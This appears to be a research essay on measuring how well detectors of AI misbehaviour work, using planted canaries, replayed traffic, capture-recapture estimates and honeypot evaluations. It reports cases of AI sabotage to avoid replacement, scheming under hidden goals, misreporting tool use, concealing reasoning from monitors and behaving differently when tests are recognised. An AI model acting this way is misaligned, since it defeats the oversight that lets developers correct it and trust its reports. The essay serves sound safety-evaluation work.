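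Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, checked whether hit rates predict how well screeners find real objects. They compared four years of records from one European airport, covering about 1.2 million inserted images and 728 screeners, with 1,184 covert tests in which recruits tried to carry prohibited items through the checkpoint in their baggage. Screeners whose hit rate was one standard deviation higher had almost 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. Hit rates therefore partly predicted which screeners would do better, but they overestimated detection of real items, since screeners found only 79% of those in the covert tests. An earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite found a moderate correlation in one data set and none in another.

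Planted items also become less informative when they are too easy. In the first half-year, about 93 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores came from real differences between screeners. By the eighth half-year, it took 189, because hit rates had climbed and most screeners scored near the maximum. Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or had learned to recognise the images. The airport replaced at least 10% of its images each year, so many would have stayed in use long enough to become familiar.

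### Signs of insertion, and cases that are simply too easy

When software inserts a fake bomb at a random position in an X-ray image of a bag, the bomb sometimes appears to pass through the heel of a shoe. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 inserted images from an airport. They judged that 24% contained a visible artefact of this kind, 26% showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, and about a third had at least one of these problems. If screeners detect the artefact instead of the weapon, their hit rate overstates how many real weapons they would find.

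The same researchers later measured how much this matters in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), in which 83 screeners searched the images in a simulated task. Weapons at an odd angle to everything around them were easier to find, but weapons that appeared to pass through other objects were not. The researchers estimated that removing the odd angles would raise the airport's miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%. Excluding bags with simple contents mattered more, lowering the detection rate by about 10 percentage points. The software often put weapons in nearly empty trays, whereas a terrorist would probably choose a cluttered bag.

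A developer who plants AI transcripts should therefore consider where to put the bad act as well as whether the edit is visible. Careful editing can remove inconsistencies, as Li and colleagues did when they rewrote the terminal outputs that followed an inserted hack. But it does not make the surrounding text as hard for a detector as the surroundings a real offender would choose. Kramár and colleagues' probe, for instance, missed far more attacks when they were inside long prompts full of code.

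Artefacts of planting could be a bigger problem for a trained classifier than for airport screeners, because the classifier can pick up patterns in formatting or wording that people overlook. One check is to plant harmless cases by the same method. If the detector flags them more often than untouched traffic, it is probably reacting to the insertion.

### How planting changes the people who look

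People miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's breast screening service. They spread these cases over nine months, so the share of cases with cancer rose only from about 0.3% to 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%.

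A laboratory test alone would have suggested a miss rate less than half the clinic's, even though it used the same images and readers from the same hospital. Evans and colleagues could not isolate the effect of prevalence completely, because the radiologists knew that the laboratory session was a study. But that knowledge would probably make them less careful, and seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six laboratory readers. No radiologist in the clinic reported recognising a planted case.

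Planting more cases could make reviewers more alert, so that they perform better during the test than they would without it. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for rare letters on a screen and added extra trials that always contained a target and gave feedback. In one experiment, the students' hit rate on the ordinary trials rose from 68.0% to 75.6%. In another, students searched for two letters, but the extra trials contained only one of them, and detection of the other did not improve.

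Eye tracking suggested that this happened because the students looked first at shapes resembling the letter that appeared most often in the extra trials. If reviewers of AI transcripts do the same, planting fake cases of data theft will make them better at detecting data theft but little better at detecting other misbehaviour. Their recall on data theft will then be a poor guide to their recall on other kinds of misbehaviour.

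A detector can also achieve a higher hit rate by raising alarms more readily. In the simulations in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016), inserted targets raised the hit rate. In one experiment, however, false alarms almost tripled, to 20%, and participants were no better at telling targets from harmless images.

When bad cases are common, the people who read a detector's alerts might become more vigilant, but an automated detector that scores each transcript separately works the same way. In the earlier example of a million transcripts with 100 bad cases, only 0.9% of alerts were true. The table shows the effect of adding planted cases that the detector catches at the same 90% rate.

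| Planted cases | True alerts, real and planted | Share of all alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 0.9% |
| 60 | 144 | 1.4% |
| 299 | about 359 | 3.5% |
| 1,000 | 990 | 9.0% |

Planting more cases allows a tighter limit on the miss rate but makes reviewers less likely to behave normally. Spreading the cases over a longer period, as Evans and colleagues did, reduces this problem, though the detector or the traffic may change before the test ends.

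### What it means to detect a canary

Privacy researchers also use canaries, and their experience shows how much a result can depend on a canary's design. They insert invented records into a model's training data and test whether an attacker can tell which ones the model trained on. Detection is a bad result here, because it means the model leaks information about its training data.

In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) compared two attackers. One could query the trained model and see the probabilities it gave to each word, while the other saw only synthetic text that the model had generated. The canaries had high perplexity, meaning that their wording was hard for a language model to predict. With a model trained on film reviews, the attacker who could query it identified these canaries almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999. The attacker who saw only the generated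 text reached 0.620.

The model had memorised the canaries but was unlikely to reproduce such odd text when asked for an ordinary review, so an auditor might wrongly conclude that the generated text leaks very little. When Meeus and colleagues made the canaries even odder, the first attacker did better and the second fell to chance. Canaries with an ordinary beginning and an unusual ending were easier to trace in the generated text. For film reviews, the best of these raised the second attacker's AUROC to 0.760, compared with 0.673 for canaries that were unusual throughout and equally hard to predict overall.

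The result also depends on the detection method. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, trained a second model on the generated text and looked for traces of the canaries in it. This found leaks that earlier methods missed. If an auditor finds no trace of a canary, the data set may therefore be safe, the canary may be unsuitable, or the method may be too weak.

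Privacy auditors often want canaries that stand out, such as unusual text, because they are looking for the worst leak they can find. In a test of a misbehaviour detector, canaries that stand out are easier to catch than most real cases, so they make the detector look better than it is.

### Testing everything between the act and the response

Planted cases are most useful for testing a complete live process. A monitor can do well on a file of transcripts and still fail in operation because a logging change drops some messages, an alert goes to an unused queue or a tired reviewer closes it. If the tester plants cases at the start of the process and follows each one, the losses at every stage become visible, as in this invented example:

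| Stage | Planted cases remaining |
|---|---|
| Tester plants the case in the agents' logs | 60 |
| Detector receives it | 57 |
| Detector flags it | 51 |
| Reviewer judges it to be misbehaviour | 46 |

The detector caught 89% of the cases it received, but the whole process caught 77%. A better detector could recover at most six of the 14 lost cases. Fixing the logs and helping the reviewers might recover the other eight.

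A canary tests only the stages after the point where it is inserted. The fake weapons in TIP exist only on the screen, so they test X-ray inspection but not bag searches or pat-downs. Buser and colleagues give this as one reason airports still need covert tests with real objects.

Their other reason is that screeners who only ever meet fictional threats may assume a bag is safe once the software indicates that it contains no fictional item. Reviewers of AI transcripts could make a similar mistake. With 1,000 planted cases in the earlier example, 900 of the 990 true alerts are tests, so a reviewer might reasonably start to treat any convincing alert as a drill.

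Testers can reduce this risk by planting fewer cases, varying them and revealing each one only after the reviewer has recorded a decision. Evans and colleagues gave every planted mammogram a fictitious patient and told a radiologist about the test only when the radiologist tried to file an abnormal report.

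## Live-adjacent data: real traffic with unknown bad cases

Logs of real use contain whatever misbehaviour users and models produced, including kinds that no tester would have thought to plant. They also contain the harmless oddities that cause false alarms. But the logs are unlabelled, so a developer who runs a detector over a million real transcripts can check every alert but has no list of bad cases to show which ones the detector missed.

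### Archived traffic, silent runs and replay

The simplest approach is to run a detector on an archive of past conversations. Real people wrote the requests, the model in use at the time wrote the replies, and any harm was real. A developer can run several detectors on the same archive and repeat the test after every change. However, the archive may lack tool outputs, or conversations that users did not allow the company to analyse. If a filter was already blocking obvious attacks, the archive will also contain few attacks that are easy to detect.

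A developer can also run the detector silently beside the live system, so that it scores current traffic but blocks nothing. This shows whether the detector receives complete logs and keeps up with the volume. It can't show how offenders would change their behaviour once alerts led to banned accounts or interrupted tasks.

A monitor of OpenAI's internal coding agents ran on roughly this kind of live-adjacent data. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI had run it for five months on tens of millions of agent trajectories, checking actions only after the agents had taken them. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, and no real conversation triggered the highest level. Many of the moderate alerts came from staff deliberately provoking misbehaviour. Those cases are closer to canary data, so an estimate of how often ordinary work sets off the monitor should exclude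 them.

In replay, a different model writes the reply to one of the user's messages in a real conversation, and everything before that reply is left as it was. Developers can use replay to study a model before release, when it has no traffic of its own.

### Forecasting misbehaviour by replaying conversations

Williams and colleagues used replay to forecast how often new ChatGPT models would misbehave after release. They analysed about 1.3 million de-identified conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. All the conversations came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers excluded temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, and traffic from business accounts, outside developers and the coding agent Codex. Their rates therefore describe only part of OpenAI's traffic, and someone planning serious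 misuse might well prefer a temporary chat.

An automated audit searched the new model's replies to a random sample of user messages for new kinds of misbehaviour. Grader models then checked the replies for 20 known kinds, from hateful content to lying about what a tool had returned. The share of replies marked as bad in each category became the forecast of its rate after release. After release, the researchers ran the same graders on the model's real replies and compared the two rates.

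The researchers fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real outcomes, although they had improved the replay software after the model's release. The comparisons for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

One rival method used "challenging prompts", real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the real rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Replay correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 cases (92%), and the challenging prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the challenging prompts' six failures were on extremist content, where they showed no change between models. When smaller changes are included, the gap narrows, with replay correct in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16.

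OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts of actual rates had a median error of a factor of 1.5, equivalent to forecasting 15 in 100,000 when the real rate is 10. Many rates hardly changed between models, so a forecast that simply repeated the previous model's rate was hard to beat. For GPT-5.4, replay was closer than this simple forecast in 11 of 20 categories and did no better on average. Replay was more useful in the 11 categories where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and was closer in 8 of them.

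The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own deployment. This removed differences in what users asked, but the largest errors remained, suggesting that they came from differences between the replay software and the live product. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. A developer who tested a calculator-hacking detector on these replays would have had about one positive case for every 21 in the same amount of real traffic.

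Models can often recognise staged tests, but replay avoided this problem. Williams and colleagues asked separate copies of GPT-5.2 whether transcripts of that model came from real use or from an evaluation. The copies classified 5.38% of real transcripts and 5.12% of replays as evaluations, compared with 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from traditional tests. Most of these judgements seemed to be based on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions. The researchers also searched the model's private reasoning for thoughts about how it would be graded or overseen, and found them in 0.12% of real transcripts and 0.076% of replays, compared with 0.84% to 76% of transcripts from the various traditional tests. These results make it less likely that the model behaved unusually well in replay because it recognised a test.

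### When the next step depends on a tool

Replay is harder with an agent that edits files or queries a network, because its next step depends on what its tools return. The original files may have changed since, and giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues dealt with this by having another language model imitate the tools, and tried it on about 120,000 runs of Codex by OpenAI employees. To measure realism, they showed a judge model the real ending and a simulated ending of the same run and asked which was real. With a basic simulator, the judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. This raised the figure to 49.5%,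 close to the 50% expected from guessing.

They had tuned the simulator and the judge's instructions against each other over eight rounds, so another judge might have found differences that this one missed. In the system card for the later GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported that a newer judge chose the simulated run 42% of the time. OpenAI also said it could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because the replay software had changed so much since then. OpenAI has therefore published few forecasts so far that it made before release and checked afterwards.

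### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can't usually replay a company's private logs. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested whether they could use WildChat instead, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users got free access to ChatGPT in return for sharing their chats. Sheahan and Carroll took about 100,000 of these conversations, had each of five OpenAI models write a new final reply, and compared the rates of 19 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies with the rates in production.

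The WildChat rates roughly predicted the production rates. About 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the production rate, so a forecast of 10 cases per 100,000 could easily correspond to a real rate of 2 or 80. Within each category, the models ranked partly the same on WildChat as in production, with an average rank correlation of 0.57 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none). In the other study, which used three of the same models, Williams and colleagues found that forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private traffic.

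WildChat worked much less well for misbehaviour involving tools and long tasks, such as lying about a tool's output or falsely claiming to have finished work. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors in six such categories were about 37 times larger than in the others. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, so the models had few opportunities to misbehave during a long task.

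They also compared WildChat with Petri, an auditing tool from Anthropic that generates synthetic conversations to look for serious misbehaviour. For the 11 models in both sets of results, the two methods agreed on which model was better aligned in 53 of 55 pairs. Ordinary chats may therefore reveal something about a model's tendency towards serious misbehaviour, although Sheahan and Carroll point out that common faults, such as making up facts, may account for much of both scores. If so, the agreement provides little evidence about rare deception.

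### Why an accurate forecast does not validate the grader

Both studies run the same grader on replayed and real conversations and compare the outputs. A close match shows that replay predicts what the grader will report on real conversations, but it doesn't show how much misbehaviour the grader misses.

For example, suppose that 100 of every 100,000 replies are deceptive, both in replay and after release, and that the grader detects only 10 of them each time. The forecast of 10 per 100,000 then exactly matches the rate measured after release, even though the grader missed 90% of the deception both times.

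False alarms from the grader can also matter when the behaviour is rare. For GPT-5.4, the real rate of unsafe replies about self-harm was 3.7 per 100,000. If a grader wrongly marked one harmless reply in 50,000, those false alarms would account for more than half that figure.

Williams and colleagues used graders that OpenAI had already validated for its system cards, so there is some evidence that they work, but the researchers acknowledge that detecting deceptive or strategic behaviour often depends on the model revealing its intentions in its private reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. If the monitor relied on that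 reasoning, as the one for GPT-5.6 did, some of the drop in flags could reflect missed cases. Astra also did better on other alignment tests, so the improvement is probably at least partly real, but we can't tell how much from the number of flags alone.

The search for new kinds of misbehaviour has the same weakness. Williams and colleagues audited about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 and found no new kind. They calculated that any new kind occurred in at most about 3 of every 100,000 replies. But the calculation assumes that the audit would notice any new kind that appeared at least ten times. Their main evidence is that the audit picked out calculator hacking when applied retrospectively to a simulation of GPT-5.1. They call this evidence limited because calculator hacking was fairly common.

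### How many bad cases did the detector miss?

Suppose a detector flags 1,000 of 1,000,000 real transcripts, and reviewers confirm 80 as bad and dismiss the other 920. The precision is 8%, and the false positive rate is about 0.09%. This rate would barely change if the detector had missed a thousand bad cases, because there would still be about 999,000 harmless transcripts. The developer can therefore estimate the false positive rate accurately without knowing the recall, if the reviewers judge the alerts correctly.

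Recall is 80 divided by the total number of bad cases, and some of those may be among the 999,000 transcripts that the detector did not flag. Imagine that reviewers read 3,000 of these, chosen at random, and find nothing wrong. The formula used earlier for planted cases also applies here:

highest plausible share of bad cases = 1 − 0.05^(1/3,000) ≈ 0.0998%.

At 95% confidence, up to about 997 of the unflagged transcripts could still be bad. The review therefore shows only that recall is above 80 / (80 + 997), or about 7%. Reading more transcripts raises this lower bound on recall slowly.

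| Unflagged transcripts reviewed, none bad | Bad cases that the detector may have missed | Recall is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 997 | 7% |
| 10,000 | 299 | 21% |
| 30,000 | 100 | 45% |
| 100,000 | 30 | 73% |

At five minutes per transcript, reading 100,000 would take more than 8,000 hours, and the result would still depend on the reviewers recognising every bad case. If they confirmed the 80 alerts correctly but overlooked half of the bad cases in the random sample of 3,000, the upper limit on missed cases would double to about 2,000, and the lower limit on recall would fall to about 4%.

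Reviewers can often do better by reading more of the transcripts that look suspicious. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a version of this for finding rule-breaking posts on an online platform. A risk score affects a post's chance of entering the sample, but never decides whether the post breaks the rules. The analysis then weights each post to correct for the uneven sampling. If reviewers read 1 in 10 of the suspicious transcripts and 1 in 1,000 of the rest, a bad case from the suspicious group counts as 10 and one from the rest counts as 1,000.

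This saves a lot of reading if most of the missed cases scored just below the threshold. It helps much less with a well-concealed act that looks ordinary to the detector. Reviewers would probably not draw that transcript, and if they did, it alone would add 1,000 cases to the estimate.

### Checking only the alerts

If developers skip the random review and check only what the detector flagged, every confirmed case is one the detector caught, so recall appears to be 100%. Medical researchers call this verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the idea to a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes, who considered studies in which only selected patients receive the definitive test for a disease.

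The bias can persist even when reviewers check some unflagged cases. Suppose the 3,000 randomly chosen transcripts had included one bad case. Pooling all the reviewed transcripts would give a recall of 80 out of 81, or 99%. But each transcript in the random sample represents 333 unflagged ones, so a better estimate is 80 / (80 + 333), or 19%. That estimate is still very uncertain, since one bad case in 3,000 is compatible with a recall anywhere between about 4% and 90%. Pooling would also give a false positive rate of 23% instead of 0.09%, because the reviewed transcripts include every false alarm but very few of the unflagged harmless transcripts.

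*Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (2026) measured this effect in simulations of algorithms that search electronic health records. Reviewers checked every patient the algorithm flagged, but only some of the others. Ignoring this difference overstated recall by an average of 12.9 percentage points but did not affect precision. Weighting the reviewed cases correctly removed nearly all of the bias. But the recall estimates became biased again when the choice of whom to check depended on whether the patient had the condition.

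Incidents reported by staff have a similar problem, because people report misbehaviour they have noticed. OpenAI said its internal monitor had flagged every interaction that employees separately reported, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. This is encouraging, but an act obvious enough for an employee to notice is probably also easier for a monitor to detect, so the monitor's recall could be much lower on acts that nobody noticed.

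Selection can also make a detector look worse than it is. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) describes medical systems in which the easiest cases are the most likely to lack a label, because the model's confident predictions change what doctors do next. Similarly, if a live filter stops all the crude attacks, a detector tested on the remaining traffic has only difficult ones to find. Developers therefore need to record why each transcript reached a reviewer, so they can correct for the selection or at least judge which way it distorts the result.

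### Estimating the misses with a second detector

A developer can sometimes estimate the number of missed cases by comparing two detectors. Suppose detector A catches 80 confirmed cases and detector B catches 60, of which 48 are also among A's 80. B therefore caught 48 of A's 80 cases, or 60%. If B also catches 60% of all bad cases, its 60 catches imply a total of 100. In general,

estimated total = (A's catches × B's catches) / catches in common.

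This is the Lincoln index, which Cook discussed in connection with software errors. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. Here, A's catches serve as test cases for B, as planted cases would, but with the advantage that they are real. The two detectors found 92 different cases between them, so the estimate implies that there are 8 more cases that neither found, and that A's recall is 80%.

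Reviewers need to confirm the catches before anyone estimates the total. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) simulated a population in which 500 people had a disease but some of the diagnoses were wrong. The standard estimate averaged about 697. False alarms add to each detector's count, but if the detectors make different mistakes, those false alarms add much less to the overlap, so the estimated total is too high.

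A more serious problem is that two detectors may have the same blind spots. Suppose there are 300 bad cases, and 200 are concealed in ways that neither detector can catch. The detectors could still catch 80 and 60 of the other 100, with 48 in common. The estimated total would again be 100, but A's true recall would be 27% rather than the estimated 80%.

If detector B catches 20% of all bad cases but 60% of those that detector A caught, an estimate based on their overlap will be a third of the true total, and the developer can't tell this from the counts. Estimates from planted cases have the same weakness.

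Even slight dependence between samples can distort an estimate of how many cases were missed. *Estimation of population size based on capture recapture designs* (2021) gives an example with three samples, in which the second caught 60% of the cases that the first had caught and 50% of those it had missed. Treating these two samples as independent gave an estimate that the three samples together had missed 4.6% of cases, when they had missed 12.5%.

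The usual confidence interval does not reveal this. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) used a keyword search and a semantic classifier to find relevant markets in a sample of 2,000. They flagged 49 and 56 markets, with 30 in common, which gave an estimated total of 91 and a 95% interval of 78 to 104. The study noted that the two classifiers probably tended to catch the same markets, which would make the estimate too low, so it did not treat 91 as a reliable total. The same formula gives an interval of 92 to 108 for the AI example, even if the true total is 300.

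Two detectors of AI misbehaviour will often be dependent, because their developers may have used the same training transcripts, the same written definition of scheming or the same underlying model. Pairing very different detectors, such as a probe and a rule that checks for changes to log files, should help. But developers sometimes design detectors to cover each other's weaknesses. The detectors can then catch too few of the same cases, which makes the estimate of the total number of bad cases too high.

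Even if the two detectors aren't independent, B's results put an upper limit on A's recall. B found 12 confirmed cases that A missed, so A's recall can't be higher than 80 out of 92, or 87%. If A's 80 catches were the same ones as in the million-transcript example, the developer would know that A's recall was between about 7% and 87%.

That range would be much narrower for a common behaviour. If 1 in 100 transcripts contained it, a random review of 3,000 would find about 30 cases, and the share that A had flagged would estimate A's recall to within about 17 percentage points. At 1 in 10,000, reviewers would have to read about 300,000 transcripts to find as many. If the act were well concealed, they might read the right transcript and not notice it. A developer can therefore use real traffic to measure false alarms and recall on common, recognisable failures, but for rare and concealed acts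 it provides only a very loose limit on how many the detector misses.

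## Honeypot data: behaviour chosen by the subject in a situation built by the tester

Logs of real use contain few concealed bad acts, and reviewers may overlook some of those. A tester can try to produce more with a honeypot. The subject chooses the bad act without a script, so it should resemble real misconduct more closely than a staged act does. However, the positive examples come only from subjects who acted on the opportunity the tester created.

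### Decoys for outside attackers

A decoy server has no legitimate users, so anyone who logs in and starts changing passwords is almost certainly an attacker. The owner therefore gets labelled positives without judging each visitor's intentions.

But this label only separates attackers from everyone else. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) wanted to know how many attackers were AI agents. They set up weakly protected servers on 10 internet addresses and recorded 8,130,731 interactions in about three months. They put instructions in the servers' text that a simple script would ignore but a language model might follow, and used reply speed to separate models from people. They found eight potential AI agents, about one per million interactions.

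Nobody had validated the detector that flagged those eight. According to *Hunting for AI Hackers*, a post by one of the researchers, only one of the eight had also passed the speed check. Another was so slow that the researchers suspected it was a person. The detector would have counted an AI agent that ignored the planted instructions as a script, so the number of missed agents is unknown. The post lists measuring the method's precision and recall as future work. The counts date from January 2025, so they are a poor guide to how common AI attackers are now.

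Large totals can also make a honeypot data set look more informative than it is. *OllamaDrama* (2026) describes an earlier decoy, HIVE-AI, that imitated five AI services and collected 16,682 attack requests from 1,229 internet addresses in 20 days. That is about 14 requests per address. If each address belonged to one attacker using one method, the collection would contain at most 1,229 independent cases for testing a detector.

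### Which attackers take the bait

AI attackers may take bait more often than people do. In the preprint *Honeyquest for LLMs*, the security company Horizon3.ai showed 21 models the same 174 snapshots of computer systems, such as file listings and server logs, and asked them to mark which lines looked worth attacking and which looked like traps (reviewed in hrbrmstr, 2026, *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers*). The models fell for about 78% of the traps, and human testers for about 37%. The models were also better at finding real weaknesses, at about 77% against 44%.

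In about 73% of the cases where a model had already flagged something in its reasoning as a suspected trap, the model attacked it anyway.

*What the Largest Controlled Study of AI Attackers Reveals About Cyber Deception*, the company's own summary, reports 10,962 decisions and 47 human testers. The number of decisions equals 3 × 21 × 174, so each model apparently judged every snapshot three times. Repeated judgements help measure how consistent a model is, but they add no new traps or attackers.

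The models made each judgement in a single step, without tools or memory, so the result may not hold for an agent carrying out a long attack. hrbrmstr also points to a conflicting study by the security company Tracebit, in which telling AI attackers that decoys might be present sharply reduced their success. The preprint calls for more work to explain the difference.

If the difference between models and people holds in real attacks, decoys will catch a disproportionate share of AI agents. Suppose half of all attackers are AI agents and half are people, and 78% of the agents and 37% of the people fall for the decoy. AI agents would then make up 68% of the attackers caught. A detector that is good at spotting AI agents and poor at spotting people would look better on those attackers than on attackers in general.

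The decoy's design also affects the data. *Honeyval* (Vero, Kaczmarczyck and colleagues, 2026) had AI hacking agents attack decoys that imitated 16 web applications. Decoys run by a language model kept the agents engaged for an average of 78.5 requests, compared with 30.7 for decoys that followed simple rules. A detector that reads whole sessions would have much more evidence in the longer ones.

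An attack on these decoys can never succeed, so a failure could simply mean that the agent is incompetent. Vero and colleagues therefore ran the same agents, with the same configuration, against working versions of the applications, some of them vulnerable. People testing detectors could borrow this design. If a detector catches an agent less often on the working application than on the decoy, its recall on decoys is probably too optimistic. (The agents were under instruction to attack, so their sessions are synthetic data by the definitions above.)

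### Giving an AI model an opportunity

Google DeepMind gave its Gemini models opportunities to misbehave in 2026, using both simulated environments and real code.

Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar (2026) describe the simulated version in *Gram*. *Gram* builds on Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool, in which one language model plays the users and the tools while another does the task. Its 17 scenarios gave an agent some incentive to commit sabotage. Gemini models misbehaved in about 2% to 3% of runs. When the researchers told the auditing model to push for misbehaviour rather than just observe, the rate rose to as much as 8%.

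Small details of a scenario had a large effect on how often the model committed sabotage. In one scenario, Gemini had to summarise a budget spreadsheet that recommended replacing Gemini, and it committed sabotage in 6.2% of runs. The rate fell to 0.2% when an automated investigator removed a sentence about wiping the model's weights. Lindner and colleagues found more generally that making environments more realistic and removing such nudges brought the sabotage rate close to zero.

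This can mislead someone testing a detector. At those two rates, 1,000 runs with the sentence would produce 62 positives, and 1,000 without it would produce 2. A rule that flagged every transcript containing the sentence would catch 97% of the sabotage and have an AUROC of 0.74, although it can't recognise sabotage. Comparing positives only with negatives from the same version of the scenario would reduce its AUROC to 0.5.

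For its tests in real code, *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity* (Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues, 2026) used coding tasks in Google's own alignment research codebases, including the upgrade to a scheming detector described earlier. It tested three Gemini models and varied how much encouragement the prompt gave.

| What the prompt added to the task | What the Gemini models did |
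|---|---|
| Nothing | No scheming by any model |
| Encouragement to be aware of its situation or to pursue goals ("agency" prompts) | Scheming with 2 of the 10 prompts, and only by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview |
| A hidden goal, such as winning legal personhood for language models, sometimes with an agency prompt | Sometimes schemed or attempted sabotage |

The rows differ in how much of the misbehaviour came from the model. When the tester puts a hidden goal in the prompt, the motive comes from the tester, but the model still decides whether and how to act on it. This falls between a pure honeypot and the staged sabotage in Storf and colleagues' work, where the agents received the harmful task itself. Recall on prompted scheming is useful evidence, but a tester should report it separately from recall on unprompted scheming.

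The prompted runs also showed that the honeypots could detect a difference between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview schemed more often in every honeypot when given a hidden goal and an agency prompt than in the baseline settings. The absence of unprompted scheming is therefore more informative than if the tasks had offered no usable opportunity to scheme.

*AutoHoney* describes an automated way to build honeypot tests. The researchers placed honeypots in four production codebases and introduced conflicting goals through system prompts, planted documentation or cues in the code. Whether the model had a goal affected scheming more than what the goal was, and even a goal of promoting mechanical pencils led to substantial scheming. The intensity of the threat to the model and the scope of the task also strongly predicted scheming, while urgency had little effect.

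A pipeline like this could give detector developers many positive examples in realistic code. They would need to hide the supplied goal from the detector, because a model that acquired a goal in training would not have it written at the top of its transcript. Hiding the goal is harder when it is in a file that the agent reads as part of its work.

### Evaluation awareness

A model that recognises a honeypot may behave differently from how it would in deployment. Krakovna and colleagues found low rates of evaluation awareness, which usually came from the agency prompts rather than the environments. This is probably because the tasks closely resembled real internal work.

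The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found more awareness of being tested in a similar evaluation. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had models act as research assistants inside an AI company, with opportunities to sabotage safety research. They counted how often a model mentioned, unprompted, that it might be in a test.

| Model | Mentioned a possible test, without reasoning | Mentioned a possible test, with reasoning |
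|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 Preview | 12.7% | 17.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.5% | 36.3% |

They also showed each model a pair of transcripts, one from real coding work at the institute and one from a simulation, and asked which was more likely to be an evaluation. When the simulation repeated ordinary coding tasks, most models did worse than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time. When it contained a sabotage scenario, the models usually identified it, and their explanations often mentioned how sensitive the task was. The simulated tools and users were therefore fairly convincing, but the subject of the task gave the models a clue.

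Souly and colleagues argue that such suspicion would not invalidate the test if models did the same tasks in real deployment, because the model would be equally suspicious there. But they think models probably do not yet do many of these high-stakes tasks in deployment.

Google DeepMind's researchers had not tried the paired method when a reader asked about it after they published their results. One of them expected it to give higher numbers for Gemini too, but regarded those numbers as an upper bound on awareness, possibly a loose one. Recognising a test is much easier for a model that knows one of two transcripts is a test than for a model that sees a single situation with no warning. The researchers also expected a real difference in unprompted awareness, because the institute had adapted outside codebases to resemble Anthropic's and because Claude models are more aware of evaluations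 than Gemini models.

The upper-bound argument is reasonable if the model answers the question honestly, but accuracy on pairs is not itself a rate of awareness. If a model recognises the test in a share k of pairs and guesses in the rest, then

accuracy = k + (1 − k) / 2, so k = 2 × accuracy − 1.

On this simple account, an accuracy of 62% means that the model recognised the test in 24% of pairs. Counting unprompted mentions is more likely to underestimate awareness, because a model can suspect a test without writing that down. For example, GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but Souly and colleagues could not read its reasoning. Google DeepMind has an estimate for its honeypots from counting mentions but none from the paired method, so its models could be aware of tests more often than that estimate suggests.

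The problem has persisted in newer models. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reports a larger test of four later Claude models in 297 scenarios. None sabotaged the research unprompted, but all could reliably distinguish the scenarios from deployment data when asked. The paper of the same title by Kirk, Souly and colleagues adds that Opus 4.7 Preview showed notably more unprompted awareness of being evaluated.

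Awareness of being tested does not always make a model behave better. *AutoHoney* found that it typically suppressed scheming, but some models misbehaved even though they recognised the test. In the simulated Gram scenarios, awareness usually made Gemini act more safely, but Gemini sometimes misbehaved because it concluded that the test was about its ability to deceive. A honeypot data set can therefore lack misbehaviour that a model suppressed because it recognised the test, and include misbehaviour that a model performed because it thought the test called for it. The performed misbehaviour might be easier to detect if the model says in its reasoning that it is playing a role.

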